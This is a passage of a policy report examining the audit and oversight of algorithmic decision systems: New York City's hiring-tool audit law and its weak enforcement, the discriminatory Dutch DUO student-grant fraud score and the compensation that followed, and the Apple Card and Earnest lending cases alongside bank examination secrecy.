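When there isn't enough real data, an auditor may use test data, and the department has set no requirements for that data. Auditors can't use software to guess an applicant's race or sex, so the ratios leave out people who don't state them, and the employer only has to publish how many people were left out. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the reliability of data and the choice of groups among the law's main difficulties. They work for Eticas, an auditing firm that built software to carry out the law's tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

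### The search for published audits

In late October and early November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell students looked for audits and notices as a keen job-seeker might. They each spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers checked what the students found, and Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed the employers to ask whether the team had missed anything.

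Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Eleven employers had posted both.

These results don't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, may be waiting for an auditor, or may be withholding an unflattering audit. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others were required to. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

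Most of the employers in the sample had recently hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. The researchers also included employers already known to have published audits in the pool they sampled from, which may have raised the count. But the low numbers are consistent with *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), which puts the number of audits published in the law's first six months at 19.

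Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.80, more likely because employers withheld bad results than because nearly all the tools were fair by this measure. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.80, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These accounts are recollections rather than measurements, and the auditors have an interest in the subject. But one employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.80 for two groups and taken it down before the students began their search. It didn't reply when the researchers asked why, and it may have stopped using the tool.

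Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad ratio. The researchers estimate that breaking Local Law 144 costs at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and plaintiffs could use the published ratio as evidence. No federal rule protects an employer that publishes because a city requires it. A lawyer could reasonably conclude that not publishing is cheaper, as a lawyer at an AI company might after California's suit against OpenAI. The risk of federal enforcement has fallen since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise disparate-impact cases, but applicants can still sue.

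### The state checks the city's work

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. Staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, made test calls and went through cases the department had already reviewed. DLA Piper summarizes the main results, as does *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which Timko and Schmidt wrote for a consultancy in this field.

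| | City department | State auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 32 that had published audits | The same 32 |
| Problems found | 1 | At least 17 potential violations |
| Approach | Didn't use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office | Looked at the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results |

The 17 potential violations the state found are unproven, and some companies may account for several. Still, the department found only one in the same material, and that gap is hard to explain as a difference of opinion, especially since the department had a procedure for such reviews and hadn't followed it.

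Both reviews were also limited to employers that had published audits, because the 32 companies came from lists of such employers that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The department did not look for violations among the many employers that had published nothing, where the more serious ones would be.

For those, the department relied on complaints, and the state found that it received few. New Yorkers complain to most city agencies through a single hotline, 311. According to DLA Piper, operators misdirected 75% of the state's test calls about hiring tools, so those calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The department's website did not clearly explain how to file this kind of complaint, and the department had not looked into why it received so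 few.

### Why so little followed

A working hotline would not have produced many more complaints, because the people with the most reason to complain usually don't know what happened to them. The department asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, any notice they received, and an explanation of the suspected violation. A rejected applicant who never saw a notice can hardly name the software. Even the students, who had training, clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. Fewer than a third of the documents they identified as audits were audits.

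Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, which removes many cases before anyone can complain. Suppose two companies lease the same scoring software. If the first gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions and the CV and interview 30% each, the law applies because the score outweighs every other factor. If the second gives the score and CV 30% each and the interview 40%, the law doesn't apply. Applicants can't see these weights and have no formal way to challenge the employer's decision about coverage. One employer in the Cornell study hedged by publishing an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

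A bad result has no automatic consequence either. The department doesn't collect the audits in a central place, and it sends claims of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. A rejected applicant can't sue under Local Law 144 itself. An employer could therefore post a low ratio on its careers page, and no official would have to read it or ask the employer to explain it.

Weak enforcement made this worse. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state's auditors concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it. The auditors are probably right, since they had access to the department's officials and procedures. If so, the department could do more without waiting for the city council to change the law.

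### The city's answer and the changes of 2026

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The lack of evidence is a weak sign of compliance, because employers decide for themselves whether they are covered and the department doesn't look for those that disclose nothing. Under those conditions it would see little evidence even if violations were common.

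The department accepted ten of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and staff training. It also said it would consult the city's technology office, monitor the yearly audit requirement, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up ways of finding violations without them, or to investigate fully all of the potential violations the state had found. These changes should improve how the department handles complaints, but they add little risk of enforcement for employers that publish nothing.

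The department may do more under new leadership. In 2026 Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, describes plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450 and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. In September the department reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. That autumn it also issued a policy statement warning companies against using algorithms in ways that harm consumers or workers. On 20 October it proposed a rule that would stop companies from escaping liability under consumer protection law by blaming their technology.

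These steps suggest the department could now check an employer's claim that its tool isn't covered, which takes technical staff and a willingness to demand documents. But the big cases so far have been about pay, and WilmerHale mentions Local Law 144 only as an example of the rules the department enforces on algorithms. Meanwhile, the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study and a published report on how algorithmic tools, including those covered by Local Law 144, affect employees.

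### The case for the law

Defenders of the law can point out that it turned a vague demand for fairness into a defined calculation. It specifies the groups, the formula and the kinds of data an auditor may use. Two auditors with the same applicant records should get the same impact ratios, whereas X's two auditors in the EU reached opposite conclusions about its protection of children. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* calls the law the most developed audit mandate among its American and European examples. Eticas could automate the tests because the city had defined them.

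Despite its criticism, the Cornell team thinks the law has done some good, most likely by making employers pause, measure what their software does and discuss whether they need it. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law, though it still used them elsewhere.

Whether this helps applicants depends on what replaces the software. If an employer goes back to human screeners who discriminate more, applicants are worse off, and the law doesn't require any figures on human screeners. No one can say whether hiring in the city has become fairer since 2023, because there is no complete set of audits to compare from year to year. The rules on who has to use the audit method and what happens afterwards are weak, though its defenders are right that it works as a calculation.

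The researchers propose keeping the calculation but extending the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, whatever weight the employer says it gives the result. Employers would also have to file audits in a standard format in one public place. The researchers suggest a minimum impact ratio too, though they admit that any minimum would be arbitrary and blunt. A minimum would give a bad audit a consequence, but it would also give employers another reason to say that their tool isn't covered, so it would work only if the city first stopped them from avoiding the law that way.

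The department could partly close this gap without a new law, since it wrote the definition of "substantially" itself. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists the rules the department plans to make or amend by June 2027, and none of them covers hiring tools.

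## The Dutch student-grant fraud algorithm

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, did not use ethnic origin in its fraud checks, and in June 2023 it cited this as evidence that origin played no part in them. In May 2024 a study found that in 2014 DUO had been 6.2 times as likely to select a student with a non-European migration background for a home check as a student of Dutch origin. The Dutch state now expects to spend about €141 million to repay and compensate the people it checked.

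### How DUO chose whom to visit

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant. Before 2015 the difference could reach about €2,000 a year, and some students claimed it by registering at a relative's address while still living at home. After press reports about this in 2009, the education ministry and DUO designed a system of checks, which started in 2012:

1. Every student on the larger grant got a score from 0 to 180, based on three facts. Vocational students scored higher than university students, younger students higher than older ones, and students registered near their parents higher than those far away.
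2. A DUO employee went down the list from the highest score, looked up details such as the size of the home and who else lived there, and decided whom to visit. Staff skipped student houses, care institutions, couples and students with children.
3. Outside inspectors visited the address or questioned the neighbours.
4. DUO read the inspectors' report and made a decision. A student who didn't live at the address had to repay the difference and could also get a fine, of up to half that sum for a first offence.

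Inspectors made about 24,000 visits between 2012 and 2022. The score used no machine learning. Officials had chosen its three inputs after a workshop and a trial at about 80 addresses, and the software added up the points.

### The journalists' count

In June 2023 the broadcaster NOS, the investigative group Investico and the Higher Education Press Agency reported that most of the students DUO accused of fraud had a migration background. They had spoken to 32 lawyers for accused students, according to Dutch News' *Privacy watchdog investigates alleged student finance body bias* (2023). Of those lawyers' 376 clients, 367 had a migration background.

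Students who hire a lawyer aren't a random sample of those DUO checked, so the 97.6% figure justified an investigation but didn't measure the share among all students checked. Cursor's *SP calls for DUO checks to be paused* reported that DUO first responded that the algorithm contained no information on origin. DUO also claimed that nobody had raised the problem before. Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling* reported that two lawyers had voiced suspicions in 2020 and 2021, and that a student with a Turkish background had complained in 2021. He said inspectors had told his aunt that they often saw fraud among people with his background.

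The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, suspended the score and allowed only random checks. The Dutch data protection authority opened an investigation in July.

### PwC's investigation for the ministry

The ministry had led the design of the checks, and it hired the consultancy PwC to investigate. Like X with its auditors, it was choosing who would examine its own conduct. PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) draws on about 3,500 documents and interviews with 52 people. PwC accepted what they supplied as correct and complete. Two former ministry officials who had worked on the original plan refused to take part.

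PwC found no risk analysis behind the score and no formal test of it by an expert. A handful of employees chose the students, judged the inspectors' reports and imposed the penalties, with little checking by anyone else. Of the students they picked for further investigation, 69% turned out to have done nothing wrong. That share hardly changed in 11 years, and DUO kept the same method.

To test for bias, PwC needed data on students' origins, which it couldn't get in time, so it used their postcodes instead. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, publishes the share of residents in each neighbourhood who have a migration background. PwC compared students in neighbourhoods where that share was at least 40% (about a quarter of students) with everyone else. It applied the American four-fifths rule in reverse, because being selected was a disadvantage. PwC counted a step in the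 selection process as biased if the other students' chance of selection was less than 80% of the chance for students in the high-migration neighbourhoods.

The employees' desk selection failed this test in every year PwC examined, and the score failed it in 2014, 2017 and 2022. PwC said it was plausible that DUO had checked students in these neighbourhoods too often, but declined to say whether that was unlawful.

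PwC also found from the files that officials knew in February 2010, before the system started, that the method mostly picked out vocational students with surnames that didn't sound Dutch. A handover document from that June said that misuse seemed more common among minorities, and gave students of Moroccan descent as an example. The next version left this out, and the ministry never told parliament. When the minister asked DUO in 2022 about discrimination in its selection methods, DUO saw no sign of it but suggested that a third party should look. PwC found no evidence that a third party did so.

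### Testing the score on random samples

DUO commissioned its own study from Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias. *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), finished in February, uses two samples of students DUO had checked at random, 387 in 2014 and 293 in 2017. If the three inputs predicted fraud, misuse should have been more common among the students they marked as risky.

Age showed no significant link with misuse in either sample, and type of education showed one in 2014 but not in 2017. Distance had more support, but only for some distances. The two samples contained only about 25 cases of misuse in total (rates of 3.6% and 3.8%), so a larger sample might have given more support. But DUO had relied on these inputs for more than a decade without running such a test.

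The study's strongest evidence in DUO's favor is that DUO's full procedure found misuse in 38.9% of checks in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019, about ten times the rate in the random samples. Distance and the employees' own research probably explain much of this difference. But the same small team selected the students and judged the evidence against them, so some of the findings may reflect the staff's existing suspicions.

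Students' distance from their parents also counted twice. In 2014, students registered at the same address as their parents, or right next to it, had 3.7 times the average score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit. According to Algorithm Audit, this was probably because staff were instructed to look for students living close to their parents, which the score had already taken into account.

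### Measuring origin without seeing it

Algorithm Audit could not measure bias by origin until May 2024, when it got the data it needed without learning any individual student's origin. DUO told Statistics Netherlands which students were at each stage of the process. Statistics Netherlands matched them with its records of where they and their parents were born, and returned only totals for groups of more than ten people, rounded to the nearest ten. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) uses these totals for more than 300,000 grant recipients.

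In 2014, 22% of recipients had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent was born outside Europe. They made up 63.2% of the students DUO chose for a check. The table shows how many times as likely each outcome was for them as for students of Dutch origin.

| Outcome | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| A high-risk score | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Selection by staff for a check | 6.2 | 3.6 |
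| Selection by staff, high-risk students only | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Selection by staff, low-risk students only | 1.8 | 4.2 |

The 6.2 figure includes the effect of the score, because it compares all students receiving the grant. Most of the gap still arose during manual selection, where employees were supposed to apply judgement. Even among students with a high-risk score, staff were 5.5 times as likely to choose one with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced and pointed to instructions such as the one to skip student houses. PwC cites research showing that students without a migration background are heavily overrepresented in those houses, where residents often choose their new housemates.

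In 2019 the score on its own did not put these students at a disadvantage overall, partly because DUO often didn't know where the parents of students born abroad lived and put those students in an "unknown" category. Students born in the Netherlands to non-European parents were still overrepresented among the high scores. The two years also cover different populations, because from 2015 to 2023 new university students couldn't get the grant.

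PwC's neighbourhood method had made the problem look smaller than it was. Suppose that half the students in high-migration neighbourhoods have a non-European background, against 12.7% elsewhere, which gives 22% overall. Suppose also that staff choose these students at 6.2 times the rate for everyone else. Taking everyone else's rate as 1, the average rates in the two kinds of neighbourhood are

0.5 × 6.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.6

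0.127 × 6.2 + 0.873 × 1 ≈ 1.66.

When measured between neighbourhoods, a sixfold gap between students shrinks to about 2.2-fold. An auditor without data on individuals can use neighbourhood data to detect bias, but shouldn't treat the result as the full size of the bias.

### How neutral facts stood in for origin

A proxy is a fact that looks neutral but is closely linked to a characteristic such as ethnicity. Two of DUO's three inputs, type of education and distance from the parents' home, were proxies. In 2014, 63.3% of students at the lowest vocational levels had a non-European background, against 13.2% at universities. The share was about 42% among students registered within a kilometre of their parents and 11.1% among those at least 50 kilometres away. According to research PwC cites, children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents tend to live much closer to the family home after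 moving out.

Age partly offset the other two effects, because students with a non-European background were older on average and older students got fewer points. The bias arose even though DUO had no column for ethnicity, so finding it required comparing the results with data on origin from another source.

This is why DUO's own check had missed it. In 2019, after the childcare-benefit scandal, DUO checked whether the score discriminated directly, meaning whether it used origin as an input, and concluded that it did not. DUO does not seem to have considered indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule disadvantages one group without good justification.

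### Did these students cheat more often?

DUO's defenders could point to the results of the 2,810 visits its inspectors made in 2014. DUO found misuse in 1,240 cases, and 86.3% of those students had a non-European background, compared with 45.5% of the 1,570 students it cleared. It therefore found misuse in about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background and about 17% of visits to everyone else. If DUO had been sending inspectors to students with a non-European background on weaker grounds, one would expect their rate to be lower than everyone else's.

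Algorithm Audit couldn't tell whether misuse was more common in this group. The random samples were too small, and the auditors couldn't check whether inspectors or DUO judged some students more harshly during and after the visits. PwC thought the samples pointed to misuse in high-migration neighbourhoods, but found that the score missed most of it. The findings from the visits may therefore reflect a real difference, harsher judgement or both.

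Students with a non-European background were three times as likely as those of Dutch origin to get a visit that turned up no misuse. Even a real difference in misuse between the groups would not excuse these visits to students who had done nothing wrong.

### The data protection authority and the court

The authority published its findings on 11 November 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. It concluded that DUO's score had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background and that the criteria had no objective justification. Computable reports that this made the processing of students' personal data unlawful. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) adds that DUO had failed to evaluate how the algorithm worked.

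The authority was the only one of the three reviewers to rule on the law, and neither the ministry nor DUO had hired it. Before the authority ruled, the district court of Overijssel held on 29 October that DUO had obtained its evidence against one student unlawfully, because the selection process was discriminatory. Without the evidence from the home check, DUO could not support its decision, so the court annulled it.

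The reasoning could apply to every student DUO had penalised after using the score. About 80 appeals were pending. In a letter to parliament (Ministerie van OCW, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2024), the new education minister, Eppo Bruins, announced that DUO would cancel all the fines and repayment demands it had imposed this way between 2012 and June 2023. He expected this to affect about 10,000 students. The letter has the same date as the authority's report but describes the authority's investigation as unfinished, so the minister relied on the earlier studies and the court.

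### What the students got

Dijkgraaf and the head of DUO had apologised on 1 March 2024, when the government sent PwC's report and Algorithm Audit's first study to parliament. In April the minister wrote to about 5,000 students, and 83 came to meetings with officials.

Bruins's decision cost €61 million, which news reports often describe as compensation. Of this, €47 million was money that already belonged to the students or grants they should have received. The other €14 million paid for administration. Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025) puts the average at €4,700 per case.

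Compensation for harm came later. In April 2026 Rianne Letschert, education minister in the next cabinet, accepted that the state was liable, in the Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026):

| Group | Approximate number | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Visited, no penalty | 12,000 | €500 |
| Visited and penalised | 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment |
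| Visited in trials, 2009–2012 | up to 4,000 | The same amounts, if they come forward |

She expected this to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration. Together with the earlier decision, the total comes to €141 million, of which roughly €54 million is for running the schemes.

Both ministers accepted that some students who had cheated would get money too. DUO can no longer prove who lived where in 2014, and it cannot legally use the evidence it collected. Former students questioned whether DUO could judge their claims objectively. DUO will still handle the claims because it is already cancelling the penalties, and the ministry has reserved €4 million for independent legal help.

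### Who was held responsible

The state accepted blame as an institution. In answer to questions from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the minister said that a biased process did not imply deliberate selection by DUO or its staff. Algorithm Audit, which had judged past practice by 2023 standards, wrote that its study should not be used to assign guilt. It did not examine how the bias arose during desk review, where most of it came from.

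None of the investigations covered the conduct of individuals. That is defensible for the employees who followed thin instructions, but less so for the officials who saw the warning in 2010 and left it out of what they told parliament. Responsibility is also hard to assign because the ministry designed the checks, DUO ran them and contractors made the visits. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. The education budget bears the cost, so no official pays for the mistake. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) notes that there had been no judicial investigation into discrimination.

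### Faster than the childcare-benefit scandal

In the earlier scandal the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud and demanded that many repay everything they had received, often over small errors. Its risk model used nationality as an input. Families lost homes and jobs, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The national ombudsman had criticised the tax office in 2017, but a general payment of €30,000 per family came only at the end of 2020.

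DUO's students waited 17 months from the first news reports to the decision to cancel all penalties. The earlier scandal was one reason the wait was not longer. Bruins drew on the ombudsman's lessons from past compensation schemes and wrote that he did not want the government to make students go to court for their rights. The cases were also simpler. DUO had a list of nearly everyone affected, the sums were smaller, and all the decisions had the same legal flaw, so officials could cancel them without reopening each file. Bruins expected this to be cheaper than waiting for the courts.

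The response was faster only when measured from the time the news broke. DUO began the main repayments in September 2025 and expects to finish in 2028, while individual damages claims could last until 2030. A student whom DUO fined in 2012 may wait 16 years for repayment.

### What public algorithms must meet in 2026

Two general laws applied throughout, whatever technology DUO used. A public body can't treat groups differently without an objective justification, and EU data protection law requires it to assess the privacy risks before starting high-risk processing. Government auditors found in 2023 that DUO had not done that assessment. Under the Overijssel ruling, an agency that selects people unlawfully may also lose the evidence from every check that follows.

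Officials have also become warier of particular inputs. The cabinet told the Tweede Kamer that using type of education as a risk indicator calls for great restraint. A state commission on discrimination went further and advised the government to stop this kind of profiling, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. Neither the commission's advice nor the human rights assessments that government guidance recommends are binding. A law that covered only AI might also have missed DUO's score, which added up points that people had assigned.

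Agencies' checks of their own systems remain a weak point. After the childcare scandal, parliament told every ministry and agency to check its systems for indicators of origin. Erasmus Magazine's *DUO must re-examine the processing of personal data* reports that DUO has to repeat this check after auditors found fault with its first one.

In April 2026 DUO and the ministry were still working on a replacement for the old checks. Random selection treats students alike, but at a misuse rate of 3.8% inspectors have to visit about 26 students to find one who is cheating, compared with fewer than three under the old system. The ministry wants to target checks by risk again, without the bias.

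## Apple Card and Earnest: checking lending algorithms

American regulators can demand a lender's application data and test its decisions for bias. DUO used its score for more than a decade without such a check. New York's financial regulator examined Apple Card's data and decisions this way and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that included failing to test its models for bias. Public outcomes like these are unusual because most checks on lenders' models take place in confidential bank examinations.

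### The Apple Card complaints

Apple launched its credit card in August 2019. It was advertised as "created by Apple, not a bank", but Goldman Sachs decided who got a card and how much they could borrow. On 7 November a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent couldn't explain the difference. One of Apple's co-founders replied that he too had received far better terms than his wife. Within days Goldman reviewed both couples' files, raised the women's limits to match their husbands', and dropped a rule that made new customers wait six months for an increase.

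The New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises Goldman's bank, opened an investigation. It interviewed people who had complained, read several thousand pages of records and obtained data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who applied between the card's launch and the first complaints. In its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department said it had found no evidence that Goldman intentionally judged women by different standards, and no violation in the statistics either.

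The department's analysts used regression, which estimates how much each factor, such as income or debt, contributes to a decision. Including the applicant's sex as a factor shows whether women do worse than men whose finances look the same. The department concluded that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

This is a narrower finding than it may sound. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants with a long credit history and 20% of those with a short one. If 70 of every 100 male applicants and 40 of every 100 female applicants have a long history, the approval rates are

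men: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%

women: 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44%.

Women's approval rate is 71% of men's, a gap that an impact ratio like the one in New York City's hiring audits would show. A regression that controls for credit history would find no difference between the sexes, because the lender treats men and women with the same history alike. Whether the lender is fair then depends on whether it should give credit history so much weight.

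The department found that spouses who complained typically had different credit scores, and sometimes only one of them was named on the mortgage. A wife can help pay off a mortgage for years without building any record of it. The department also noted that payday lenders, who make small, expensive short-term loans, don't usually report customers who repay, while unpaid loans often appear on credit reports. It wrote that a lawful score can therefore "reflect and perpetuate societal inequality", and that its finding on Apple Card did not show that access to credit was equal.

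### How much the clean result is worth

The Apple Card finding deserves more weight than a clean audit that a company has paid for, because the regulator chose the question, it had legal power over the bank, and the sample was large enough that chance is unlikely to have hidden a big gap. But outsiders can't check the analysis, because the department did not publish the factors it controlled for, the size of any remaining difference, or how it identified women in the data. American lenders generally may not ask credit card applicants their sex, so analysts often have to infer it from first names.

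The sample also covered only New York, so it probably left out the couple who started the controversy. They lived in a state with "community property" law, where spouses generally share what they acquire during the marriage, and New York has no such law.

The department did fault Goldman's treatment of customers. Federal law makes lenders give reasons when they refuse credit, but not when they set a low limit. Goldman could explain its decision on every complaint the department sent it, citing reasons such as missed payments or existing debt, but the customers had received no such explanation. The department blamed a rushed launch and internal deadlines. Apple's website now explains how Goldman sets credit terms, and in June 2020 the companies started a programme that tells rejected applicants how to qualify. Nearly 5,000 of them had been approved by the time of the report.

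The department imposed no penalty. In 2021 New York had cleared only Apple Card's lending decisions. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, ordered Apple and Goldman to pay more than $89 million over other Apple Card failings, including mishandled transaction disputes.

### Earnest and the college default rate

Earnest makes and refinances student loans. Its refinancing model scored each applicant, and applicants with higher scores got better interest rates. Until September 2017, the score depended partly on the "cohort default rate", a US Department of Education measure of how often a college's former students default on their loans.

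Two nurses with the same salary, debts and repayment record could therefore get different offers because one had gone to a college where many other students defaulted. A college's default rate may help predict defaults, but using it penalises people for what their classmates did. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in its *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement it filed in court, that the variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than white ones. The document does not quantify the difference.

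Dropping the variable may not have removed its effects. The state alleged that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, which it began offering in 2019, at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. A model that learns from old decisions can reproduce their bias even without the variable that caused it.

The criticism also covered Earnest's underwriters, the employees who assess applications. Until 2018 they could overrule the model, using a five-page list of factors with no written policy on how to balance them. For example, an applicant with a job at a top law firm might get a discount. When staff turned someone down, they had to choose the reasons from a drop-down menu that lacked some of the educational factors in the model, so some applicants got a letter with the wrong explanation.

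### Missing tests as a ground of liability

Massachusetts's case against Earnest relied partly on a lack of test results, whereas New Mexico used Meta's own test results against it in court. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest failed to test its models, or the individual variables in them, for disparate impact. Earnest's policy required its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion was fair, but no employee ever sent one.

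The state treated this failure as a violation in itself, under a Massachusetts law against unfair and deceptive business practices. It argued that Earnest had advertised its technology and that customers could reasonably expect the company to use it lawfully, with adequate safeguards against discrimination. On this theory, a regulator has to show that the company used the models without taking reasonable care, and a missing test is good evidence of that. The regulator doesn't have to prove that every model was biased.

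Earnest denied the allegations and settled without admitting any of them, so no court ruled on the state's theory. The state also had evidence that the college variable caused actual harm, so the case doesn't show whether a failure to test would be enough on its own to establish a violation. Still, after the settlement, lenders can no longer assume that they are safer if they don't test their models.

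The terms follow the allegations closely:

| What the state alleged | What Earnest must do |
|---|---|
| It did not test its models for disparate impact | Test them every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee |
| It used the cohort default rate | Keep that variable, and college rankings, out of all its models |
| Until June 2023 it automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card | Drop the rule, and test its other automatic rejection rules every year |
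| Underwriters overruled the model without clear rules or records | Train underwriters, review their decisions every year and keep records for four years |
| Rejection letters gave wrong or vague reasons | Use models whose decisions people can interpret, and check that the reasons are accurate |

Earnest must also keep an inventory of its lending models, with the data used to train each one, its settings, the dates it was in use and its test results. These records should let an investigator find out years later why a model rejected someone. Staff must be able to report concerns about bias without repercussions.

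Earnest had up to 330 days to review its own compliance, correct any faults and report to the attorney general, and it must then report every year for three more years. It may hire an outside reviewer but doesn't have to. The attorney general can demand the raw data, which is a stronger check than the twice-yearly reports that Meta must file in New Mexico. But the settlement doesn't require Earnest to publish its test results, and the state must keep the company's confidential information secret. The settlement also bars Earnest from claiming that the state has approved its practices.

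### Examinations the public can't read

Most checks on banks' models don't lead to a public document like these two. Examiners from the bank's regulator ask for a model's documentation, the bank's own tests and a sample of its decisions. They describe any faults in a report of examination, and the bank has to respond. If it doesn't fix a serious problem, the regulator can impose a formal order, which is usually public.

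The New York department's Apple Card report cleared Goldman publicly. It also mentioned that the same unit had found improper practices at other lenders over the previous year, including giving staff too much discretion over loans. The department had those problems corrected but did not name the lenders, so their customers were not told.

Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information*, an essay by the legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown, describes three legal foundations for the secrecy of bank examinations: examiners can go to prison for disclosing their findings, the Freedom of Information Act exempts examination reports, and the Federal Reserve treats the information as its own property, so a person who leaks it may be stealing from the government. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, generally requires a bank to get permission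 before it discloses its own report, even if the result is excellent.

Regulators defend the secrecy by arguing that examiners, like the NTSB's crash investigators, need people to be candid with them, and that bad news can destroy a bank that might have recovered. The OCC (2026) says careless disclosure could drive away customers and investors and potentially lead to bank runs. William Isaac, a former chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), argues against publishing the ratings that examiners give banks. He writes that roughly half of the banks with the worst rating ultimately recover.

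The risk of a bank run is a strong reason to keep a report confidential when it covers whether a bank can pay its depositors, but a much weaker one when it covers whether the bank's credit model is fair. Few people would withdraw their savings because a bank's software underrated women. Banks' candour with regulators matters in both cases, but a regulator could protect it by publishing the result and the method while keeping the bank's internal documents private. New York did roughly that with Apple Card, though the result was favourable to the bank.

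Disclosing more about a bank's condition could help or harm financial stability. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, and *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) argues that outsiders might have raised the alarm if they had known more about its position earlier. But an earlier alarm might also have started the run sooner.

The harm to accountability is easier to see. Conti-Brown writes that examiners come across practices that hurt consumers, including racial profiling, and often choose not to disclose them. An applicant rejected by a biased model can't use the examiners' findings to complain or sue, and will probably never know the findings exist. Outsiders also can't judge whether the examiners were thorough.

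In August 2026 the OCC proposed to relax its confidentiality rules, and acknowledged that the existing rules hinder government accountability. Banks could share examination findings without permission in six situations, such as merger talks or the hiring of a senior executive. None of these would help a rejected applicant much. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that the proposal would also put a 25-year limit on the strictest confidentiality, so findings on a credit model examined in 2026 might become available in 2051. Conti-Brown had asked for a delay of "years, not decades", but said he would accept decades.

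### Model-risk guidance in 2026

Examiners' standards matter more when nobody else can inspect a bank's models. From 2011 the main American standard was guidance on "model risk", the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or because staff misuse it. On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced that guidance. The new version still covers how banks should develop, test, monitor and oversee models, including those they buy from vendors. But according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it.

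The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, and said they would soon ask for information on how banks use them. They also excluded simple rule-based software with no statistical or financial theory behind it, so the guidance might not cover an automatic rejection rule like Earnest's. At the same time, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

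Model-risk guidance has always been mainly about whether a bank's model predicts what it should, not whether it discriminates. A college's default rate could pass that test while putting Black applicants at a disadvantage. Catching this requires a separate fair-lending check, and federal regulators have been cutting back on those checks. The OCC removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair-lending examinations, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). In August, the OCC and FDIC told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks, according to Sanneh's *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (2026).

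### Discrimination without intent

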